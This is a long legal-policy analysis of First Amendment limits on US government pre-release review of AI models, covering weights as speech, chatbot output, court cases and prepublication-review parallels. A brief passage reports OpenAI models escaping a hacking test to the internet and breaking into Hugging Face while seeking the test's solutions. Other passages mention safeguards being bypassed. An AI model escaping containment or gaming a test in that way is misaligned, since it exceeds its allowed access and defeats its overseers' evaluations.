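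Defense Distributed presented its case as ideal for settling the disagreement between the appeals courts. But the company chose not to add more detail, so the justices might prefer a case with evidence about how people use the files. They could also take up only the question about Texas, which would leave the disagreement about code unresolved.

The Supreme Court's public record of filings in *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that on September 18, New Jersey declined to respond. Six days later the Court asked for a response, which suggests that at least one justice wanted to look more closely. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25. As of December 2, the Court had not decided whether to hear the case.

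### The argument that weights are not speech

Most of the debate about weights began in 2024. In April, Rozenshtein argued that computers use weights as instructions and that people do not use them to exchange ideas. Two months later, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) defended the constitutionality of California's Senate Bill 1047 in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. The bill would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that a model lacked extremely dangerous capabilities or to take precautions against misuse. The governor vetoed it that September, so no court ruled on it.

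Their argument has four premises:

1. No human writes the weights, because an automated training process produces them.
2. No human can read them.
3. They therefore do not carry a message from one person to another.
4. Safety laws restrict weights for what they enable people to do, not for what they express.

On this view, a licence to release weights would not be a prior restraint on speech.

The main reply to the claim that nobody writes weights is that people decide what a model learns by choosing the training data and setting the goals of training. Similarly, a photograph can be speech even though the photographer does not choose the number for each pixel. The comparison is imperfect because a photographer usually knows what the picture shows. Salib and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, a subject its engineers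 probably know nothing about.

The argument that weights aren't speech because nobody can read them has a similar weakness. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, pointed out that nobody can read the marks on a CD-ROM or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable without a machine, yet they carry speech. But a CD contains a particular work that someone made, while a model can produce endless new texts.

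Readability is also an unstable basis for a legal rule, because the same file could become speech if better tools made its weights readable, even though it would be just as dangerous. Salib and colleagues acknowledged that leading experts had begun to interpret a medium-sized model after months of work.

Defense Distributed's petition contains a reply to the claim that weights carry no message. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian & Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a parade even though it had no single, narrow message. But few people would recognise a file of several billion numbers as expression, as most people do with a parade.

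The premise about what weights enable is the most convincing, especially for hacking. A model that can break into a computer is dangerous because of what it can do, regardless of the opinions it expresses. The premise is less convincing when the feared capability is explaining in words how to do something, such as make a pathogen, because a rule against that restricts information. Salib and colleagues reply that courts already allow restrictions on some very dangerous speech, such as speech that is part of a crime.

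Rozenshtein allowed two exceptions. Restricting weights could violate users' rights if it stopped people from using a model, just as a government could not ban a video game by claiming that the game's object code was not speech. Someone might also release weights to protest AI regulation. The First Amendment would apply to that protest, but the government could still restrict it for an important reason unrelated to the message.

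### The argument that weights are speech

Paradis disagreed in July 2024. He distinguished a language model's algorithms, which tell a computer what to do, from its weights, which are the data the algorithms work on. The weights encode an enormous body of human writing that people have selected and arranged. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided that month, the Supreme Court recognised that curating other people's speech is expressive. Paradis concluded that laws restricting the creation or release of language models must pass strict scrutiny.

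Critics can challenge the distinction between data and instructions because data can also be a tool, as an aeronautical chart is for pilots. Rozenshtein similarly argued that even if weights are a kind of scientific data, people mainly use them to make a computer do something. A court following *Corley* would probably care more about what a computer could do with the file than about whether engineers called it data.

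Training on speech is not enough to make weights protected speech either. A spam filter may learn from millions of emails, but blocking it would not censor the people who wrote them. Paradis limited his argument to language models and assumed that models trained on subjects such as protein folding would get only the protection that scientific data gets. The developer of a protein-design model could therefore have a weaker claim than a chatbot developer, even if both models posed biological risks.

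A better argument is that human choices shape what a model says. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. Paradis cited China, where officials examine training data and model responses to enforce political rules. An American licence that depended on a model's political balance would plainly restrict expression. But the licence example does not show that the government must meet the same test when it delays a model because the model is good at hacking.

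Paradis noted that courts have sometimes upheld national security restrictions under strict scrutiny, so developers might not always win. He also thought the government could regulate many algorithms more easily than weights.

Rozenshtein and his colleagues therefore have the better argument when a licence depends only on a measured dangerous capability, but Paradis does when officials can consider the choice of training data or the opinions in a model's answers. A licensing office with vague standards could decide on either basis, and a developer might not be able to tell which it had used.

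### What has changed since 2024

The Third Circuit's ruling strengthened the case against treating weights as speech. Krause rejected the same broad reading of *Junger* that Rozenshtein had criticised, and both relied on Kerr's work. But she made the answer depend on evidence, so a developer could try to prove that people use a particular set of weights to communicate.

Another part of the 2024 argument has weakened. Rozenshtein wrote that even if people have a right to use AI models, most do not need the weights because they use models over the internet. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's letter restricted that kind of access too, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By October, Vagle was describing open-weight models as "surging in popularity" in the United States and elsewhere. More people could now argue that a restriction on weights prevents them from using a model.

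Both sides also have more at stake than a state bill that never became law. EFF has used "code is speech" to oppose export controls on language models, arguing that free expression requires access to them. In June 2026, thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quoted Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, urging supporters to move beyond the slogan and find cases whose facts show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is a form of expression. This is good advice under the Third Circuit's test, since Defense Distributed lost because it relied on a general claim about its files.

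Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argued that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

Developers may also benefit from exceptions in the export rules. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an exemption for openly published weights in the export controls announced in January 2025. The Commerce Department abandoned those controls that May. The Harvard Law Review essay on Fable 5 argues that the general exception for widely distributed software reflects First Amendment values of free access to information. But the government can change its regulations, so an exception gives developers less security than a constitutional right.

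### One model released in three ways

Suppose an AI model is very good at hacking, and the government requires its developer to get a licence before releasing any part of it. The developer wants to publish the source code for training and running the model along with a research paper, post the weights for anyone to download, and sell API access.

| Release | Sixth Circuit's rule | Third Circuit's rule | View that weights are not speech |
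|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Speech | Probably speech, if the developer shows that programmers read it to learn ideas | Speech |
| Open weights | Unclear, because *Junger* was about source code | Depends on who uses the weights and why | Not speech, with rare exceptions |
| API access | *Junger* does not apply, because customers receive no code | Probably not protected as code | Not a release of weights, though users may have a right to use the model |

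The developer's strongest free speech claim is for publishing the source code, which the government also has the least reason to restrict. Someone with the code but not the weights would still need the training data and a great deal of computing power to recreate the model. The developer has a much weaker claim to publish the weights, which contain most of what makes the model dangerous.

A judge applying the Third Circuit's test would notice that the weights are numbers people cannot easily read, and that most people download them to run the model. Both facts favour the government. But a university group that released a small model so other researchers could study how it stores facts would have a better case than a company that released one for customers to build products. Courts could even reach different answers for two publishers who posted identical weights, so a licensing office would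 find it hard to know in advance when the First Amendment applied.

A developer that offers access to a model through an API would have to rely on its own right to provide the model's answers, or on its customers' right to receive them.

The developer might still need a licence even if it convinced a court that the weights were speech. Under *Junger* or *Corley*, a judge would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The government could argue that it restricted the model because of its hacking ability, as the studios in *Corley* successfully argued about the DVD program. But the developer could still challenge the licensing procedure. The *Bernstein* panel objected to the officials' unlimited discretion, which would remain a problem even if the government had a good reason to require a licence.

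### Why the procedure matters either way

Vagle concluded that the government should build First Amendment protections into any system for licensing weights, whether or not weights are speech. The disagreement among the courts supports this advice, because officials cannot know which rule a judge will apply. If they include the protections and the courts later decide that weights are not speech, they will have spent some time and money on making fairer decisions. If they omit the protections and a court follows *Bernstein*, the court could strike down the whole licensing system, and developers could release dangerous models while officials wrote new rules.

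Salib and colleagues also accepted that, even under the easier constitutional test, California might violate the First Amendment if it rejected developers' safety certifications without reading them or deliberately set standards that nobody could meet.

If these protections required officials to prove their case quickly, they might fail to stop a dangerous open-weight model because their tests were inconclusive. But the short restraint that *Freedman* allows would give them some time to finish testing.

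## Chatbot output and developers' choices as speech

Officials could also question a model before release, read a sample of its answers, and refuse permission if they found the wrong kind. This would be a prior restraint if the answers were somebody's protected speech, and a broad one, because blocking the model would block every harmless answer it could have given. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a court order that stopped a newspaper from publishing because of articles in its earlier issues. But people had written those articles, and nobody writes a chatbot's answers in the same way.

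A chatbot's answer could involve the rights of the model, the developer, or the user, who could be treated as either the answer's author or its reader.

### Whose speech is an answer?

The model itself has the weakest claim to speech rights. Peter Salib, one of the scholars who argued that weights are not speech, made a broader case in a law review article, *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. He pointed out that the First Amendment does not protect even all human speakers, since it excludes foreigners living abroad, and that a federal appeals court once refused such rights to a talking cat. The law professors Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argued in 2016 that existing law left room for computers to have speech rights. But the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, said in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that it knew of no case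 in which anyone had claimed them for an AI system.

The user has a better claim to be the author. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that AI is the user's instrument, so a limit on its answers restricts a person. Mark and Scher see output as the user's amplified speech, even when the model distorts what the user meant. Salib instead compared the user to someone who asks a friend for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo. The friend writes the poem, and any mistake about the recipe is the friend's. A user who posts a chatbot's slogan adopts it as speech, but only after the model has produced it.

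This comparison works when a user asks for a poem, but less well when a user pastes in an essay and asks the model to correct the grammar. In the second case, Salib would treat the model as a tool for speech, like a loudspeaker, and apply intermediate scrutiny.

Users' right to read chatbot output has the widest support. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) defended treating output as speech because otherwise the government would decide what AI may answer. At a September panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), he put listeners' rights ahead of developers' rights, pointing out that Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though Aristotle had no First Amendment rights.

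Salib accepts that listeners have a right to hear speech but considers that right weak when the speaker has no rights. He relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the government refused a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American academics wanted to hear. The Supreme Court ruled against the academics because the government had a legitimate reason for the refusal. Sunstein thinks the result depended on the government's special power over immigration. Salib replies by citing *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which the Court let California stop journalists from interviewing particular prisoners face to face.

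But governments also have unusual authority over prisons, so neither case is a close match for someone using a chatbot at home. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which Mark and Scher cite, is closer. A law required the post office to hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it burdened the addressees' rights, even though the propaganda came from abroad. A court that followed *Lamont* would give a chatbot's readers more protection than Salib expects.

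Developers can claim a right of editorial choice. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority reasoned that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, even if it uses an algorithm. FIRE argued that a developer makes similar choices when it selects training data, rates a model's answers and adjusts the model.

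Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in a separate opinion that when people decide which posts to remove and use an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out their expressive choice. But she suggested that the law might treat a company differently if it let an AI tool determine what was hateful. FIRE replied that people teach the tool what counts as hateful.

Salib answers that training sets only a model's general traits. A developer could give a model Buddhist values, but the model would still talk about the weather and the Beatles, and would often express views the developer rejects. He compares the developer to a mother who teaches her child to be kind. If the child then says she loves Aunt Jennifer, nobody takes this as the mother's opinion. Salib also denies that owning a model makes its output the company's speech, since a company's speech rights come from the people in it.

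He is right about most individual answers. But developers can influence general traits such as political slant, so his argument is weaker when officials object to slant. He also accepts that training a model might be expressive, even if its answers are not. At the September panel, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center similarly said that some of what developers do is expressive but much of it is not. She thought courts would find it hard to separate the two.

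### What courts have held

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had become attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. The company asked Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in central Florida, to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, and in May 2025 she largely refused. According to a report on the Free Speech Center's website, she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". This left the question open, although Courthouse News described the decision as a ruling that language models are not speech.

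She also let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's answers. The two parts of her order are in some tension, because that right applies only if the answers are speech.

Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, blamed part of the confusion on Character AI's strategy. The company relied on its users' rights to avoid calling itself the publisher, which could have hurt it in a defamation case. Goldman thought words strung together were obviously speech and that Judge Conway should have asked who was speaking. Conway had faulted the company for comparing chatbots to video games without explaining how they were alike. She also relied on Justice Barrett's doubts, which were open questions and not a holding of the Court.

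The company later settled, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported in July 2026. Conway's order therefore remains one trial judge's preliminary view.

FIRE pointed to other courts that had implicitly treated AI output as speech. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge blocked a California law against deceptive AI-generated content about election candidates. Salib could explain this result, because people who share a fake video adopt it as their own speech. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host had embezzled money. The ABA Journal reported that a Georgia judge ruled against the host. FIRE argued that output must be speech if it can defame someone. This argument is a fair point against Conway's doubt that an answer is speech at all, but it does not settle whose speech it is.

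Several disputes in 2026 tested related arguments, though none concerned government review before a model's release:

- **June.** Florida's social media law returned to Judge Robert Hinkle, who again treated content moderation as protected. He sent the case to trial, according to Mike Masnick, who writes for the website Techdirt.
- **August.** A federal court in San Jose ruled that the First Amendment protects a company's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026).
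- **September.** A judge ruled against the AI developer xAI in its challenge to a Minnesota law on "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticised the judge for holding that xAI's loss of speech rights was not "irreparable" because it had waited almost three months to sue.
- **October.** A widow who says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

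If judges applied the San Jose ruling to chatbots, a developer's safeguards might, oddly, get more protection than its model's answers. A developer that trains its model to refuse a topic is blocking speech, while the answers the model does give look more like recommendations.

FIRE cited an older principle that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly causes irreparable harm. After the xAI ruling, a developer that spends three months negotiating with officials who have delayed its model may no longer be able to rely on that principle when it sues.

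### The developer's own statements

Some developers write documents that set out the values a model should have and use them in training. Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution. People write these documents for other people to read, so they are speech even if a model's answers are not. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, Nicolas McMullan and Frazier (2026) consider these documents the most effective place to influence a model's values, but warn that regulating their contents conflicts with the First Amendment.

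They also describe the federal government's growing interest in models' values. In July 2025 the White House issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government, and procurement rules followed in December. These rules apply to models the government buys. A buyer has more freedom than a licensing office, because choosing one product does not stop anyone else from using another.

The government went further in its dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models over concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued in March, and Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked both measures.

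In August Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* quotes her finding that the government had no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model". She also found that neither the Constitution nor the statute the government invoked allowed "sweeping penalties" based mainly on the company's criticism.

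Lin's decision did not end the dispute. Observers expected the government to contest it, and Anthropic had a separate, narrower case pending in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., over a different rule that the Pentagon was using to label the company a supply chain risk.

Lin's decision protects a company's criticism of the government, which is plainly speech. The decision does not establish that Claude's answers are also speech, or that officials may not test them.

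The government's lawyers told Lin that AI models are so "staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, an argument that could return in disputes over model review. It is partly true, but officials who cannot check a model may judge its developer instead and treat the developer's opinions as evidence that the model is unsafe. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warned that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk.

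### Three rules for refusing a model

Suppose Congress created a licensing office and gave it one of these rules:

- **The attack rule.** The office refuses release if the model gives real help with attacks on infrastructure.
- **The slant rule.** The office refuses release if the model's answers show a political slant.
- **The values rule.** The office requires changes to the developer's statement of values before release.

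The table estimates how each rule would fare, assuming that the office also followed fair procedures.

| Rule | If output is not protected speech | If output is protected speech |
|---|---|---|
| Attack rule | Probably valid | A narrow version might survive strict scrutiny |
| Slant rule | Doubtful | Almost certainly invalid |
| Values rule | Almost certainly invalid, because people wrote the statement | Almost certainly invalid |

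Under the attack rule, officials object to the damage an answer could cause, whatever opinion it expresses. Salib compares this to *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Supreme Court upheld limits on where adult cinemas could operate. The city identified the cinemas by the films they showed, but its aim was to prevent crime. Similarly, an official has to read an answer to know whether it would help someone attack a power plant, but would block it to protect the plant.

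Unless the model carries out the attack itself, a developer could reply, as in the debate over weights, that the rule restricts information. Salib thinks a ban limited to the most dangerous answers, such as instructions for making the nerve agent VX, might survive even if a judge agreed and applied strict scrutiny. But users can often trick a model into giving answers close to the ones its developer trained it to refuse, so he wants the ban to include a safety margin, which might also cover instructions for making tear gas or rat poison. A judge could find the wider ban too broad. Paradis, who favours strict scrutiny for laws aimed at language models themselves, accepts that precedent supports banning AI-generated instructions for crimes such as murder for hire.

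The slant rule would require officials to decide what a politically neutral answer is. The majority in *Moody* rejected this kind of aim, reasoning that a state may not interfere with private speech to achieve the ideological balance it prefers. One expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* warned that the government could require chatbots to recognise only two genders if their output had no protection. FIRE imagined officials making every model leave out the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War.

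The government may not require newspapers or social media companies to get a license that depends on their political balance, even though they could sway an election. Supporters of the rule might argue that a slanted model with millions of users could sway one too, but that risk doesn't distinguish the model from a newspaper or a social media company.

The slant rule is most likely to survive under Salib's approach, but even he has doubts about it. The law in *Kleindienst* singled out communists, which suggests that the government may sometimes target a viewpoint when the speaker has no rights. But he acknowledges that this part of the decision may depend on its immigration and national security setting, and that the government could not target an opinion merely because it disliked it. He thinks the government could more easily restrict false answers, if officials did not treat unpopular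 opinions as errors.

Under the values rule, officials would be editing a statement that the developer's staff wrote, so nobody would need to decide who speaks when a chatbot answers. In *Hurley*, the Supreme Court refused to make parade organisers include a group whose message they did not want to convey. The government could argue that a statement of values is partly a design specification, since a model trained to help with every request would be dangerous. But the office could test the finished model under the attack rule and let the developer decide how to fix any failures, so rewriting the statement would restrict more speech than safety requires.

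Officials could still use the attack rule to punish a developer for its opinions. Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". If officials cited only a failed test, a judge would have much less evidence of such a motive, especially if the test was classified.

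## Which failures model review is likely to repeat

A failure of prepublication review is likely to recur in model review if its cause is present there too. The table applies this test to the six main failures.

| Failure | Cause in prepublication review | Is the cause present in model review? | What 2026 has shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Agencies refer manuscripts to one another, deadlines do not bind them, and authors who hear nothing must wait | Partly. On paper a developer who hears nothing may go ahead, but no time limit covers the trusted-partner stage | GPT-5.6 reached the public about two weeks late, and Fable 5 was offline for almost three |
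| Scope creep | Widening the duty to submit costs an agency little, and almost any text might contain a secret | Yes. Almost any capability might be dangerous, and no statute sets limits | Officials went from testing models to approving customers and restricting foreign testers |
| Vague standards | Phrases such as "pertains to" leave reviewers wide discretion | Yes, and the threshold for coverage is classified | The government kept the whole framework secret |
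| Conflict between agencies | An agency can object after another has approved | Yes. Several offices share the work | The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 after the government had spent weeks helping to test it |
| Political interference | Political appointees can repeat or take over a career official's review | Yes. The testers have no legal independence | Commentators suspected hostility to Anthropic, but nobody proved it |
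| Weak appeal | Appeals stay inside the agency, and judges defer to it | Yes, and export decisions are exempt from most court review | No court ruled on the Fable 5 restrictions before they ended |

The scope of government review has grown quickly. In May, *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* (thezvi) described CAISI's tests as carrying no consequences, but the White House had already refused to let Anthropic give more companies access to Mythos. By late June officials were approving OpenAI's customers one at a time. In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for "every new frontier model".

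In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) warned in May that review would expand. China began requiring platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public AI services in 2023. Regulators then withheld approval until a model's answers fitted official ideology. China's example is weak evidence about the United States, because China's government already censored political speech, and there is no public evidence that American officials have made a model's political answers a condition of release.

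The secrecy affects some developers more than others. Fortune (2026) reported on August 6 that the public and much of the industry did not know the thresholds, which models were covered, or who the trusted partners were. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A smaller company can ask officials whether its model is covered, but it has no published rule to check the answer against.

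It is also unclear who is responsible for testing. In May NIST described CAISI as the industry's primary contact for testing. The next month, Amazon's concerns about Anthropic went to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, as Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) pointed out. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

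The move might reduce conflict between agencies, but it would put the testers closer to the president's political staff. Critics quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) feared that officials could alter or mute the center's findings, while others hoped it would gain influence and money. CAISI has little protection either way. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no law defines its responsibilities.

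The Commerce Department's restriction on Fable 5 lasted until the department chose to lift it, although its legal authority was doubtful. Some observers had expected judges to prevent the worst abuses. Just Security predicted that the courts would "immediately" frustrate any permit scheme without plausible backing in a statute, but the department's letter on Fable 5 did cite a statute.

### What a reviewer has to lose

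Reviewers can expect blame for clearing something harmful but seldom face any for delaying something harmless. If an official thinks a release has a one percent chance of causing serious harm, the public would want the official to weigh that risk against the release's benefits. But the official gets little credit for the benefits and could lose a career over the harm, so waiting is safer for the official even when the risk is very small.

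The evidence that this incentive affects manuscript reviewers is indirect. The incentive would explain why the CIA asked Marchetti for cuts it later dropped, and why Hayden thought the agency's internal processes would keep widening what counted as secret. Reviewers may also have cut too much out of habit, or because they knew less than the author about what was already public.

Model testers face the same incentive but are less certain about the danger. Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that a drug's risks are bounded and measurable, but that a model can fail in ways nobody anticipated. An official who certified a model as safe would therefore be responsible for failures that no test could have ruled out. The UK's AI Security Institute avoids this problem by never certifying or endorsing a model as safe, and it describes its tests as "not 'government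 safety certificates'".

Officials who delay a well-known model do face political pressure, however. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 both drew public complaints within days, whereas few people notice when a retired analyst's memoir is late. The incentive to delay is therefore probably weakest for the best-known models and strongest for those of small companies, whose customers and allies are less vocal.

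### Where the comparison is weak

Model review is less likely than prepublication review to develop a backlog because of the number of submissions. The CIA's board received more than 8,400 submissions in 2015, while five companies had testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. CAISI could still run short of staff, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

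These companies are also rich and have good lawyers, unlike most authors, but they have not been eager to sue, and Anthropic chose to negotiate. Lyons adds that established companies can absorb the cost of review more easily than startups, so a large developer might tolerate a slow system that also holds back its competitors.

Officials can measure models, which should make standards less vague. A tester can set a model a hacking task, count how often it succeeds and let someone else repeat the test. Prepublication reviewers cannot test a paragraph about a CIA station this way. But a model's score depends on how much computing power the tester uses. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's warning in July 2026 that cheaper tests could understate a model's hacking ability. A threshold is therefore precise only if officials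 also specify the testing budget, and a developer cannot check a classified threshold.

Testing a model can also be dangerous, unlike reading a manuscript, so asking for more tests is not always the safer option. In July, OpenAI's models escaped to the internet during a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the models were looking for the test's solutions.

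A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The comparison with books therefore fits open-weight models better than hosted ones. Withdrawing a hosted model also cuts off people who already depend on it, such as Legion LegalTech's programmers, which manuscript review rarely does.

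A delay that would only annoy a historian could make a model nearly worthless to its developer, because developers replace their models so quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9 and launched GPT-6 Sol 75 days later. A 30-day delay would have used up 40 percent of that period. If GPT-5.5, which came out in April, had been held back for the 233 days that Fallon waited for his book, OpenAI would have released two newer models first.

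Foreign developers may also release equivalent models while an American one is under review. Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* compares this to restrictions on encryption, which determined criminals could avoid by getting encryption elsewhere. The argument is weaker for a model well ahead of its rivals. Officials who worry about falling behind China have a reason to finish quickly that a manuscript reviewer lacks.

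### Are the disputed manuscripts typical?

Disputes over prepublication review are a biased sample, and someone who studied only lawsuits would greatly overestimate how often review fails. Castro cites "years of disputes" over this much narrower system as a warning about model review. But only five authors brought *Edgar v. Haines*, while agencies were reviewing thousands of submissions a year. In 1983 the CIA's average review took less than two weeks, and Knight reported political control of the correspondence only in Bolton's case.

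Lawsuits also don't reveal some failures, such as unjustified cuts that authors accept and articles they never submit. Some evidence of delay comes from the CIA's inspector general, not from angry authors.

The disputes are therefore better evidence of how review can fail than of how often it fails, so they cannot show what share of AI models will wait too long. Even a low failure rate could matter more for models than for manuscripts, because there are few models and each has many users.

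### What voluntary testing shows

The other objection is that governments have tested models before release since 2024 without causing the problems in the table. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected testing times from developers' own reports, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking its results. The list leaves out the many models whose developers did not publish a duration. These are its entries for the two government testers:

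| Model | UK institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Access seven days before launch | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 8 days | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 working days | One week |

METR, a private testing group, had three weeks for GPT-5. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. The UK institute had less than a sixth of that minimum for Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another private group, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because designing the experiments would have taken too long.

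The testers still learned a good deal. By December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models and found ways around the safeguards of every one, though this took 40 times longer than it had two years earlier, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in 2025 models began completing hacking tasks that usually require ten years of experience, whereas in 2023 they could complete only those suited to someone with less than a year's experience.

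The institute could also work quickly. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that it published findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. CAISI's findings are harder to judge because the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

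There is no public sign that this testing held up a release. In May thezvi wrote that CAISI's tests had not appreciably slowed releases, and the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not blocking any. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI's chief executive called the new federal review of Astra, the company's next model, a "productive process". OpenAI had good reason, however, to stay on friendly terms with the reviewers.

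This record shows that government testing can be fast. But the testers could not refuse a release, so nobody could blame them for allowing one, and the developers decided how long the testers had. In June, officials who could apply more pressure held back Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. These are only two cases, but they suggest that the power to block a release causes more delay than testing does.

The voluntary record also shows that testers may have too little time, a problem the manuscript disputes would not have predicted, and that they may lose access altogether. Even before the White House's request in September, Anthropic had declined to let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

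### Five predictions

If the shared causes matter as much as the table suggests, the following should happen by the end of 2027:

1. **Secrecy.** The government will not publish the full text of its July 2026 framework by June 30, 2027. In October it claimed that it could not release even parts of the records it found, according to Bot Mutiny. Official publication or a court-ordered release of the full text by that date would prove this wrong, but a leak would not.
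2. **Delay.** Federal review will keep at least one American model from general release for more than 30 days after its developer was ready to launch it. The prediction fails if no developer, official or court filing confirms such a delay by December 31, 2027.
3. **Scope.** The government will make a capability other than hacking, most likely help with biological weapons, a ground for treating a model as covered. This is wrong if no law, order or official statement has done so by December 31, 2027.
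4. **Conflict.** One federal office will restrict a model after another has cleared it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do not count. The prediction fails if no official document or major news organisation reports a new case by December 31, 2027.
5. **Appeal.** No federal court will decide whether the government acted lawfully in delaying or restricting a model's release on security grounds. A ruling on that question by December 31, 2027, including one that grants or refuses a temporary injunction because of it, would prove this wrong.

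## Design features that would avoid the failures

Most of the failures come from rules the government could rewrite. Critics of prepublication review have drafted replacements for many of these rules, and several would also work for AI models. Each replacement has a drawback, usually that it takes away officials' freedom to wait or change their minds.

### A clock that binds the reviewer

The intelligence agencies' 2024 directive shows why a target deadline is not enough. According to Just Security, agencies must "strive to complete" a review within 30 business days, or 90 days for a book. An agency that runs late must give the author a reason and an update every four weeks, but it does not have to finish by any fixed date.

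Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway, law professors and former national security officials, describe an extreme case in Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 5* (2020). Nada Bakos, a former CIA analyst, submitted a book in October 2015 and got no response until August 2017. All but one of the agencies that wanted cuts refused to discuss the cuts with her until she sued.

Goldsmith and Hathaway want a binding 30-day limit on review. In 2022 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How the Biden Administration and Congress Can Fix Prepublication Review* proposed limits that depend on length: three days for a text under 1,500 words, 14 days for one of up to 10,000, and 30 days for anything longer. An agency that received a manuscript by referral would get its own full period. For AI models, a single deadline covering every agency would be better, because a second 30 days would harm a developer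 much more than it harms most authors.

The rules must also define when the review period starts. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, pointed out that the launch of GPT-5.6 left both this and the grounds for an extension undefined. The period could start when the developer has handed over the model and the documents on a published list. The office would then have two days to say what was missing. Without that rule, a developer could use up the review period by answering questions slowly, and officials could restart it by asking new ones.

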